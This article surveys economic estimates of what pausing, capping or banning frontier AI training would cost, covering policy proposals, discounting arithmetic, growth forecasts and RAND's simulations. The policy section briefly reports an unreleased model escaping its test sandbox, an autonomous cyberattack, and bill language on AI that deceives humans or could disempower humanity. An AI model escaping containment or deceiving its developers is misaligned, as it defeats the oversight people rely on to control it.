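# Estimates of the economic cost of pausing or capping frontier AI development

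## What a pause or cap would stop, and how its cost is counted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them. Training builds a model by adjusting it on huge amounts of data with specialized chips, and inference runs the finished model for users. Proposals to restrain frontier AI mostly target training, because new abilities come from it. Supporters fear that people will lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they want time for safety work to catch up. Such proposals date back to at least 2023, and by the fall of 2026 members of Congress and the head of a leading AI company were calling for some form of restraint.

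If better models would have made workers more productive or sped up research, a pause or cap would delay those gains or prevent them permanently. Economists can estimate this loss, but only once they know which policy is meant, and public debate uses the word "pause" for several different policies.

### Four policies with similar names

A halt to new training is the simplest of these measures. Existing models usually stay in use, and nobody trains a more capable one until the halt ends. OpenAI imposed such a halt on itself in August 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a system. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes the pause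 as partial. A company that stops part of its training while its rivals continue gives up far less than an industry that stops altogether.

A compute cap limits the computation that a developer may use to train one system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single elementary calculation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a threshold through limits built into chips, registries that track where the chips go, and controls on exports and production. They report that regulatory proposals often mention 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as an initial ceiling, though crossing it would bring closer scrutiny rather than an automatic stop.

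Under a cap, developers can still find ways to get better performance from the same amount of computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this progress would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and they want an expert panel to revise the threshold as models need less compute to reach a given performance. A fixed cap would have quite different costs from one that is repeatedly lowered, because models would keep improving under a fixed cap, though more slowly. If regulators lowered the cap to match each gain in efficiency, models might hardly improve at all, and the cap would have much the same effect as a halt.

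In a slowdown, development continues at less than full speed under a rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for one in September 2026 under the name of "pacing". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was explicit that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

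- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this one alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on safety research. An economist can estimate the cost of such a delay. Amodei would not go further than delay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

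A lasting ban forbids one kind of AI and has no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, in a bill that also contains a pause. The ban on superintelligent AI would be permanent, while the pause on advanced development would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison.

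The cost of the bill depends on how much AI it would stop, which is disputed. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), counted six such traits, any one of which would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Schlangen noted that the sponsors had already said today's models were automating research. If courts took Schlangen's reading, businesses would lose the models they already use as well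 as the better ones they were waiting for. On Casar's description, they would lose only some of the better ones.

### From forgone output to a single sum

The cost of any of these policies is the present value of forgone output. Each year's forgone output is what the economy would produce if nobody restrained AI development (the no-pause path) minus what it would produce under restraint.

Present value converts a stream of future amounts into one sum today. A dollar now is worth more than a dollar later because it can earn interest. At 5 percent a year, $61 grows to about $100 in ten years, so $100 of output forgone ten years from now counts as $61. In *What is progress worth?*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines giving people cash every year instead of some extra technological progress, with payments just large enough that they would be equally happy with either. The value of the progress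 is then the amount that would have to be invested today, at a market interest rate, to fund all those payments.

For a delay of D years the calculation has a compact form, because output in any year is then what it would have been D years earlier:

**Cost = Σ [Y(t) − Y(t − D)] ÷ (1 + r)^t, summed from t = 0 to t = H**

Here Y(t) is output in year t on the no-pause path, r is the discount rate (the interest rate in the example above), and H is the horizon, the last year counted.

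A careful estimate delays only the output that the restrained systems would have added, because a pause in AI training would not set back the whole economy. Farms and building firms, for example, would keep improving at their usual pace. Taken literally, the formula delays all output by D years. If the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI, applying it to a one-year delay gives a loss of about 2 percent of output in every later year, even if new models would have contributed nothing.

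Five choices determine the estimated cost of a pause or cap: what would happen without it, what it stops, how long it lasts and how much the economy catches up afterwards, the discount rate, and the number of years the estimate covers.

Forecasts of growth without a pause vary widely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and quote people in the AI industry who expect 10 to 15 percent, 30 percent or even 100 percent. Higher growth makes the loss from a pause larger. If output grows faster than the discount rate, the present value of each year's loss is also larger than that of the year before, so the total rises without limit as the horizon lengthens. At 30 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate, each additional year adds about 24 percent more to the total than the previous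 year did. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the choice of horizon.

Modeling what the policy stops is harder. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a short forum post, asked how much growth the world would lose if frontier training stopped but other AI work continued. Teams could still fine-tune existing models (adjust them with a little further training), improve the software around them, run data centers more efficiently, and reorganize companies to use them. All of this would raise output under a pause or cap and so lower its cost. Guthmann had seen no great analysis of the question. One poster's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the state of the field, where few estimates measure the cost of a pause directly. Most take growth models that economists built to forecast what AI will add, then remove a year or a technology from them.

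### A late gain and a lost one

Suppose that new models would raise American output, now about $30.6 trillion a year, by 10 percent in equal steps over ten years, with no further gains after that. Suppose also that the rest of the economy grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. A permanent ban on those models would forfeit the whole gain, and the present value of the lost output over all future years is about $90 trillion. A one-year delay would cost about $2.6 trillion, because each step would arrive only a year late and output would be back on its original path after the last one.

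The ratio between those two sums does not depend on the 10 percent. A one-year delay that only postpones the gains costs about 3 percent of what a lasting ban on the same systems would cost, because the discount rate is 3 percentage points above ordinary growth. Two analysts can therefore agree about everything AI will do and still publish figures more than thirty times apart because one has priced a delay and the other a ban.

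An economy that pauses AI development catches up automatically only if the gains from AI eventually end. If AI keeps adding to growth every year, an economy that starts a year late stays a year behind and permanently loses output. Faster progress after the pause could still close the gap, since chips may pile up and researchers may keep having ideas while training is stopped. Any figure for how much faster is a guess, and a wrong guess could be expensive.

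### A trillion dollars from a tenth of a point

If growth is 0.1 percentage points higher for one year and then returns to its old rate, output stays about 0.1 percent higher permanently, because later growth builds on a higher base. Clancy calculated the gain for the United States in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, using one year of 2.1 percent growth instead of 2 percent. Output per person is about $90,000, so the gain is $90 per person each year, or $30.6 billion a year across 340 million people. The average American is about 40 and has 25 working years left, and over those years the gain adds up to $765 billion.

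That is less than $1 trillion, and the rest of the estimate comes from health. Clancy assumes that the faster year also adds about 1.8 days per person to life expectancy, which is 5 percent of the usual yearly rise. He values that time at $282,000 per year of life, the low end of a range from the US health department. This adds $479 billion and brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but the health portion depends heavily on the value given to a year of life. At the top of the department's range, $1.5 million, that portion alone would be $2.55 trillion.

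Clancy's quick version ignores discounting and stops after 25 years. These two shortcuts pull in opposite directions, and a fuller model that drops both also gives $1.2 trillion. For income alone the effect is easy to see. Below are the present values of that $30.6 billion a year, if it grows with the economy at 2 percent:

| Discount rate | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
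| 3 percent | $284 billion | $662 billion | $3.1 trillion |
| 5 percent | $257 billion | $526 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 7 percent | $233 billion | $427 billion | $0.6 trillion |

"About a trillion dollars" is a fair estimate at ordinary discount rates if one counts the cost indefinitely, though those rates span a fivefold range. Over ten years, the discount rate makes little difference.

Clancy was writing about policies such as more research spending, not about AI. In June 2026, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind applied the argument to AI pauses. With the gain turned into a loss, the argument implies that a pause that takes a tenth of a percentage point off one year's growth costs a trillion dollars. But Clancy assumed the tenth of a point, so anyone estimating the cost of a pause has to show how much growth a halt to frontier training would remove, which could be much more or much less. The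 trillion-dollar figure also assumes that the loss is permanent. If the economy makes up the lost ground after three years, the forgone income at a 5 percent discount rate is about $85 billion, a twelfth as much. I would not call either figure the cost of a pause, because both assume the same slowdown and differ only in whether the economy recovers from it.

### Why output, share value and revenue do not add up

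Besides forgone output, people arguing about restraint cite the fall in AI companies' share prices and the revenue those companies would miss. It is a mistake to add all three losses together.

Suppose an AI company would sell $10 billion of services a year, at a profit of $2 billion, to firms that would use them to produce an extra $15 billion of goods for the public. If those sales are blocked, the public loses $15 billion of goods a year. That figure already includes the company's lost revenue, because the firms would have paid for the services out of the $15 billion. The lost profit is part of that revenue. The company's market value also falls by about $20 billion, which is what investors seeking a 10 percent return would pay today for the future profits. Adding 15, 10 and 20 counts the same profit three times and mixes annual amounts with a sum for all years.

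Even the $15 billion is an upper limit, because the engineers and electricity would go to some other use, and the value of what they produce there should be subtracted. Forgone output measures the loss to society as a whole, while share value measures the loss to the owners, some of whom may live abroad.

Money already invested in AI is not an additional cost of a pause, because investors have spent it whether or not a pause follows. A pause would take away the output that the chips and buildings could still have produced, and forgone output already includes that loss. For scale, Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, replied to the worry that slowing down means losing America's bet on AI that the whole investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth.

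## How fast the economy would grow without a pause

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares nine of them, from banks, consultancies, academics and people in the AI industry. Anyone estimating the cost of a pause has to assume a figure in that range for what AI would add without one, and this choice affects the estimate more than any other.

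### One delay at three growth rates

In a simple example, an economy produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the American economy, and would grow 2 percent a year without AI. AI raises its growth rate for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. A one-year pause delays the ten years of faster growth by a year. For the first ten years, output is lower than it would have been without the pause, and in the eleventh it returns to the no-pause path.

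If AI adds a to the growth rate (0.02 for 2 points), the loss in year t is 30 × a × (1.02 + a)^(t − 1) trillion dollars. With a 5 percent discount rate, the delay costs:

| AI adds to yearly growth | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 10 | Present value of all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $30 billion | $36 billion | $0.25 trillion |
| 2 points | $600 billion | $854 billion | $5.5 trillion |
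| 28 points | $8.4 trillion | $89 trillion | $251 trillion |

The pause is the same in every row, but the bottom figure is about a thousand times the top one. The 28 percentage points correspond to total growth of 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Other assumptions matter much less. In the middle row, the cost is $6.1 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate and $5.0 trillion at 7 percent. A two-year delay costs roughly twice as much as a one-year delay. If the fast growth still ended on its original date, the economy would never make up the lost year, and the cost would be $23 trillion, about four times as much.

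### Adding up tasks

The lowest forecasts come from task-based models. These treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and AI makes some of them cheaper. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated the best-known low estimate in 2024. The final version, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), relies on a form of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small cost savings across an economy:

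**Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

Acemoglu estimates that AI affects only about 5 percent of output. The first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, which implies an average saving of roughly 14 percent on the affected tasks. Acemoglu later lowered the maximum to 0.66 percent. Either figure is about 0.07 percent a year, the bottom of the published range.

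The share is small because Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard tasks than on easy ones. Easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, have a clear measure of success. Hard tasks, such as working out why a patient is coughing, depend on context, and often nobody can tell right away whether they were done well. The early studies of AI's benefits mostly covered easy tasks.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu in 2024 but reached a very different forecast because they put different numbers into it. Acemoglu's numbers also predate every AI system now in use, so his estimate is more useful as an early, low reference point than as a current forecast. The formula itself is accurate for small changes but becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

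AI Frontiers compares the 0.71 percent with 18 percent, from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and calls the difference 25-fold. According to Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the 18 percent is growth in a single year, in a scenario where AI automates all work within 20 years. The 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, so the 25-fold figure greatly understates the gap, which is more than 200-fold when both are expressed as yearly rates.

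### When AI does the research

In a task-based model the boost eventually ends. Once AI has taken over the tasks it can do, output stays higher but growth falls back to its old rate. Research-feedback models add a loop that could keep growth high, or make it rise further:

1. AI systems do research, which adds to the number of researchers.
2. The extra research produces more ideas. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a machine.
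3. The ideas raise output from the same workers and equipment.
4. The extra output pays for more chips and more AI systems, which do more research.

Today human labor interrupts this loop, because a richer economy can buy more machines but not more people. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, sets out the standard reasoning. Output depends on capital, labor and ideas. Doubling capital and labor would double output even without new ideas, because the economy could build and staff a copy of every existing factory and office. If AI can replace the workers, a richer economy can buy more of both inputs, and any new ideas raise output further.

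Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because good ideas get harder to find. Several of these models use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research effort must grow about three times as fast as productivity to keep productivity growing steadily.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modeled two effects that can speed up growth. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, where growth has no upper limit.

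*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same team's column for general readers, estimates that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automation matters most in hardware research, where automating a task has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

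These thresholds are based on past returns to research, which may not hold when machines do the work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which presents its estimates as judgments, gives about a 50 percent chance that better AI software could by itself keep AI progress accelerating. The chance is about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips. Faster progress in AI would not guarantee faster growth in output. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all production work, including building more machines, but that automating research alone might not have that effect.

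### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute in September, uses one task-based model to compare low and high forecasts. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. It assumes people still do construction, cleaning and other physical work.

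Korinek and colleagues split Acemoglu's two inputs into three that economists can measure separately: the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use. They multiply these together and by labor's 60 percent share of income. In the middle scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent higher productivity by 2030. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equal to a 57 percent gain.) GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because automation makes capital more valuable and firms install about 14 percent more of it.

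| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which all start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge only after 2027. By those estimates, AI could affect about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time, so it was doing roughly 1.4 percent of the economy's work. That is too little to expect explosive growth, even if Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent figure is right.

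Faster research contributes almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and its effects take decades to build up. The model cannot produce a singularity, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. The 15 percent growth therefore comes from automating office work, and in this model it would have to fade once AI did most of that work.

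The extreme scenario requires a great deal of new capital, with a capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI. GDP rises by 32 percent in that scenario, but by 21 percent if investors supply capital less readily and by 43 percent if they supply as much as anyone wants at an unchanged return.

These gains should not be used directly as an estimate of what a pause would cost. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI, but most pauses would leave existing models in use and so keep part of the gain. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk, which Jones has weighed against growth in separate work.

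### The bottlenecks behind a forecast of 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas published their reply to predictions of double-digit growth the same month. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the 10 to 15 years that their baseline covers, even though they show that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. They also cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in AI's abilities has begun.

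Part of Moll and Imas's case is arithmetic. Growth of 4.7 percent a year makes a country twice as rich in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6 percent, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas expect most people would predict much lower growth if first asked how much richer they will be in 15 years.

Their economic argument is about bottlenecks. Most products need many different tasks, and a large supply of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis still needs nurses and operating rooms. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustration by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of all inputs to the economy, and GDP rises by only 19 percent over decades.

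The figure depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, where lower values mean tighter bottlenecks. If a share s of inputs becomes unlimited, the rest stay fixed and σ is below 1, output is multiplied by:

**(1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

If s is one half, Jones's 19 percent gain corresponds to a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, the same automation would double output. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so the gain could be modest or enormous.

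Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume low substitution in a model where machines gradually take over both production and research. Even so, according to Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. This is one of the most cautious forecasts, but Jones also co-authored a scenario with 15 percent growth by 2030.

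Moll and Imas list five conditions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

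The spending condition has a historical precedent in farming, which once employed about 40 percent of American workers. As machines made food cheap, people spent their money on other things, and farming's share of the economy shrank. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that AI will have a similar effect, moving spending toward a "relational sector", where customers value a service because a particular human provides it. The more people spend there, the less automation elsewhere adds to growth.

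The condition about buyers has weaker support. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, also by Imas, describes an imaginary island with 100 workers and 10 rich owners who already eat all the fish and coconuts they want. Then someone invents nets that catch fish without workers. The workers lose the wages they used to buy fish, the owners don't want any more, and output could fall. But this result depends on the owners having nothing else to spend or invest their money on, which is hardly true of the rich in a real economy.

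The research condition does not seem necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent with almost no contribution from research, and Trammell and Korinek get very fast growth from automated production alone. The condition therefore does not belong in an argument that multiplies five probabilities to show that double-digit growth is unlikely, at least for growth that lasts only a few years.

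### What defenders of explosive growth answer

Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks in their model do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A bottleneck limits growth only while people still have to do the scarce task. The disagreement is therefore about speed. Moll and Imas's claim covers only 10 to 15 years, so both groups could be right if the explosion came later.

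Defenders also appeal to history. Income per person in the richest countries has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, but growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* points out. Some poorer countries have also grown at double-digit rates while catching up, by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The leading economy cannot do that, but these cases show that a country can build and reorganize that fast.

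Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in GATE, AI set off surges in growth more easily than expected. The research group Epoch AI built this model to bring economists and AI practitioners closer together, but the two groups still disagree widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would resolve only part of the disagreement.

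In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it will not. Under the terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth would be just fast enough for MacAskill's side to win.

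### Signs that would tell the forecasts apart

AI Frontiers traces the whole range of forecasts to three assumptions and proposes a test for each:

| Question | Low forecasts assume | High forecasts assume | Evidence for the high forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work can AI do? | Mostly easy tasks | Steadily harder tasks as models improve | Pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain |
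| How fast will businesses adopt it? | Regulation, licensing and liability cause long delays | Profits overcome the obstacles | Use speeds up in health care and other regulated fields |
| Can it automate research? | It gives a one-time boost | AI researchers multiply with computing power | Research output grows with computing power instead of the number of scientists |

Relative wages could be a misleading test of how much AI will raise growth, because a growing gap between office and manual pay would fit both a small effect and the largest one in Korinek and colleagues' model. AI Frontiers would take falling wages for copywriters and steady wages for tradespeople as a sign that Acemoglu is right that the effect is small. But in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations also fall, ending up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while other wages end up 34 percent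 higher.

Adoption is a better guide, and it explains much of the gap between Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, and the OECD, whose models give barely 0.5. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favored the skeptics, with AI use below 10 percent in most sectors. Korinek and colleagues cite a higher overall figure from the US Census Bureau, which found that 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in late 2025. Neither figure measures the share of work that AI does, which is what matters for growth.

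AI Frontiers also found no acceleration in science. That finding is out of date for mathematics, given the Navier–Stokes solution in September. Faster growth in output would require a similar acceleration in fields that depend on laboratories, clinical trials and factories.

### When the horizon decides the answer

In the three-row example, AI stops adding to growth after ten years. If AI keeps adding to growth indefinitely, the economy never makes up the lost year, and the present value of each year's loss equals the previous year's multiplied by (1 + growth rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate).

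If AI adds 2 percentage points to annual growth, the economy grows 4 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, so each year's loss counts slightly less than the previous year's. The one-year delay costs $5.5 trillion over ten years and $15 trillion over thirty, and the total can never exceed $60 trillion. If AI adds 28 points, the delay costs $251 trillion over ten years, $2.4 quadrillion over twenty and $20 quadrillion over thirty, and the total has no upper limit. In that case, extending the horizon from ten years to thirty multiplies the estimated cost by about 80, even though the assumptions about AI stay the same.

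The total can have no limit even without explosive growth. With a discount rate of 5 percent, growth of 6 percent a year is enough, and that is not far above what Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

If the economy grew that fast, though, a discount rate of 5 percent would probably be too low. After ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be almost fourteen times as rich. People who expected this would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer much higher interest. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, but they note that their model omits this link between expected growth and interest rates, and that including it could raise the return substantially.

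At a discount rate of 8.3 percent, the ten-year cost of the delay in the 28-point case falls from $251 trillion to $202 trillion. If the discount rate instead rose to stay one point above growth, at 31 percent, the ten-year cost would be $62 trillion, and the total over all future years would be finite, at $840 trillion. If the discount rate were two points above growth, that total would halve to $420 trillion.

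## RAND's price for a year's delay and for a lasting ban on autonomous AI

Few economists have estimated the cost of restraining AI development. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, an American research organization, estimated two such costs in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025). The report compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as a person, work without supervision and can copy themselves. The difference in output between the two is the cost of a lasting ban on autonomous AI. Sytsma also estimated what the economy would gain by reaching a key point in Agent World a year sooner, which gives the cost of a year's delay.

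Sytsma calls the two worlds extremes and expects a mixture of them. Early forms of autonomy were already appearing in 2025, so a government that wanted Tool World would have to withdraw some existing systems as well as block new ones.

### How AI workers add to output

Both economies produce output from capital, labor and technology:

**Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65**

**Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65**

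Here K is capital (machines and buildings), A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI workers. One AI worker does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The top of that range allows for a machine that works around the clock and is also about twice as productive as a person.

If there are as many AI workers as people and each does one person's work, effective labor doubles and output immediately rises by 57 percent. Output reaches double its original level once investment has doubled the capital stock too. Tool World cannot get this boost because its labor force can grow only as fast as its population.

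The Tool World equation has no term for AI. AI can raise output there only by helping researchers improve technology, so software that halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return adds nothing directly. As a result, Tool World is only 3 percent richer in 2045 than an economy with no AI. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds 1.6 percent by 2030, though part of that comes from AI that replaces workers. Sytsma probably undervalues assistive AI and so overstates the cost of banning autonomous AI.

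### How research improves technology

In both worlds, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

**Growth rate of A = λ × R ÷ A^φ**

R is research effort, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Sytsma chose the constant λ so that technology improves by 0.9 percent in 2025. (This form of the equation fits Sytsma's description of it. The printed form, read literally, implies an exponent of 0.55 where the description implies 0.45, which makes little difference.)

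In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AIs do research themselves, and each counts as 1 to 20 human researchers.

Sytsma attributes the φ value of 0.45 to research by Bloom and colleagues that other growth models also use, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts the figure for the whole economy much higher, at 3.4. Of its 14 estimates, only the one for computer chips (0.2) and one of the two for cotton are below 0.45. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the economy-wide figure at 3.1, or 2.4 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

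If φ is 0.45, the economy needs 1.4 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate each time technology doubles. It needs more than five times as much if φ is 2.4, and almost nine times as much if φ is 3.1.

Sytsma let φ rise or fall by up to 0.03 as AI takes over research, and found that a shift of 0.01 could change the growth gap between the two worlds by nearly a percentage point. If φ were anywhere near 3, AI researchers would speed up growth much less, although AI workers would still add to production directly.

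### How spending on chips becomes a workforce

The number of AI workers depends on how much computing hardware the economy has:

**N = χ × stock of computing hardware**

The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on new hardware each year. The low figure is close to the world's spending on cloud services in late 2024, and the high figure would be comparable to a wartime effort. Chips get 15 percent cheaper every year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025.

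The conversion rate χ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01 and can rise over time. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, AI workers can help create more AI workers, and χ goes up as chips get cheaper. By 2045, χ has risen 1.4-fold in the weakest version of this feedback and about 26-fold in the strongest. In the strongest version, a dollar therefore buys more than 650 times as many AI workers in 2045 as in 2025. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more hardware.

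Sytsma presents the range for χ as based partly on the human brain, but the range implies that AI workers need far more computing than a brain does. By the report's arithmetic, a machine that computes as fast as a brain needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for a day's work, or roughly a quarter of a petaFLOP-day (the computing that a machine running at 10^15 operations a second does in a day). The range for χ corresponds to between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days per worker before takeoff. Even the most efficient AI workers thus start out using about 400 times as much computing as the brain estimate, and with the strongest feedback they still use about 16 times as much in 2045. A higher χ would mean more AI workers and a costlier ban, so this choice of range lowers the cost estimate, while the low φ raises it.

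### What 1,000 simulations gave

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a random combination of values from these ranges. In each run, both worlds started with the same output, capital, population and technology.

| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

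On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's. In 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when AI workers need a lot of computing power, the economy buys little hardware, and each AI worker is only slightly better than a person.

A few extreme runs pull the average up to 3.6. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only 65 percent richer than Tool World by 2045. In some runs it is several orders of magnitude richer, and a single run in which it was 1,000 times richer would add 1 to the average.

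To find out which assumptions matter most, Sytsma trained a statistical model to predict the growth gap from the inputs, then shuffled one input at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The conversion rate χ mattered most. The share of GDP spent on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers were also important, and the rest much less so. Sytsma rates χ and the productivity of AI researchers "highly speculative", with no direct evidence behind them, and hardware spending "weakly grounded".

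For this reason, the share of runs with a given result reflects the ranges Sytsma chose and how the draws are spread within them, not the probability of that result. For example, 90 percent of runs have a χ above 0.001 if the draws are spread evenly across the range, but only a third do if they are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. Sytsma does not specify which method the simulations used, and the choice could change the median considerably.

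The runs also suggest a threshold in AI's share of all researchers. When that share is below a quarter, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. When it is 90 percent or more, the gap in yearly growth by 2045 is very large, but Sytsma is inconsistent about its size, giving more than 15 percentage points in one place, 25 or more in another and more than 30 in a third.

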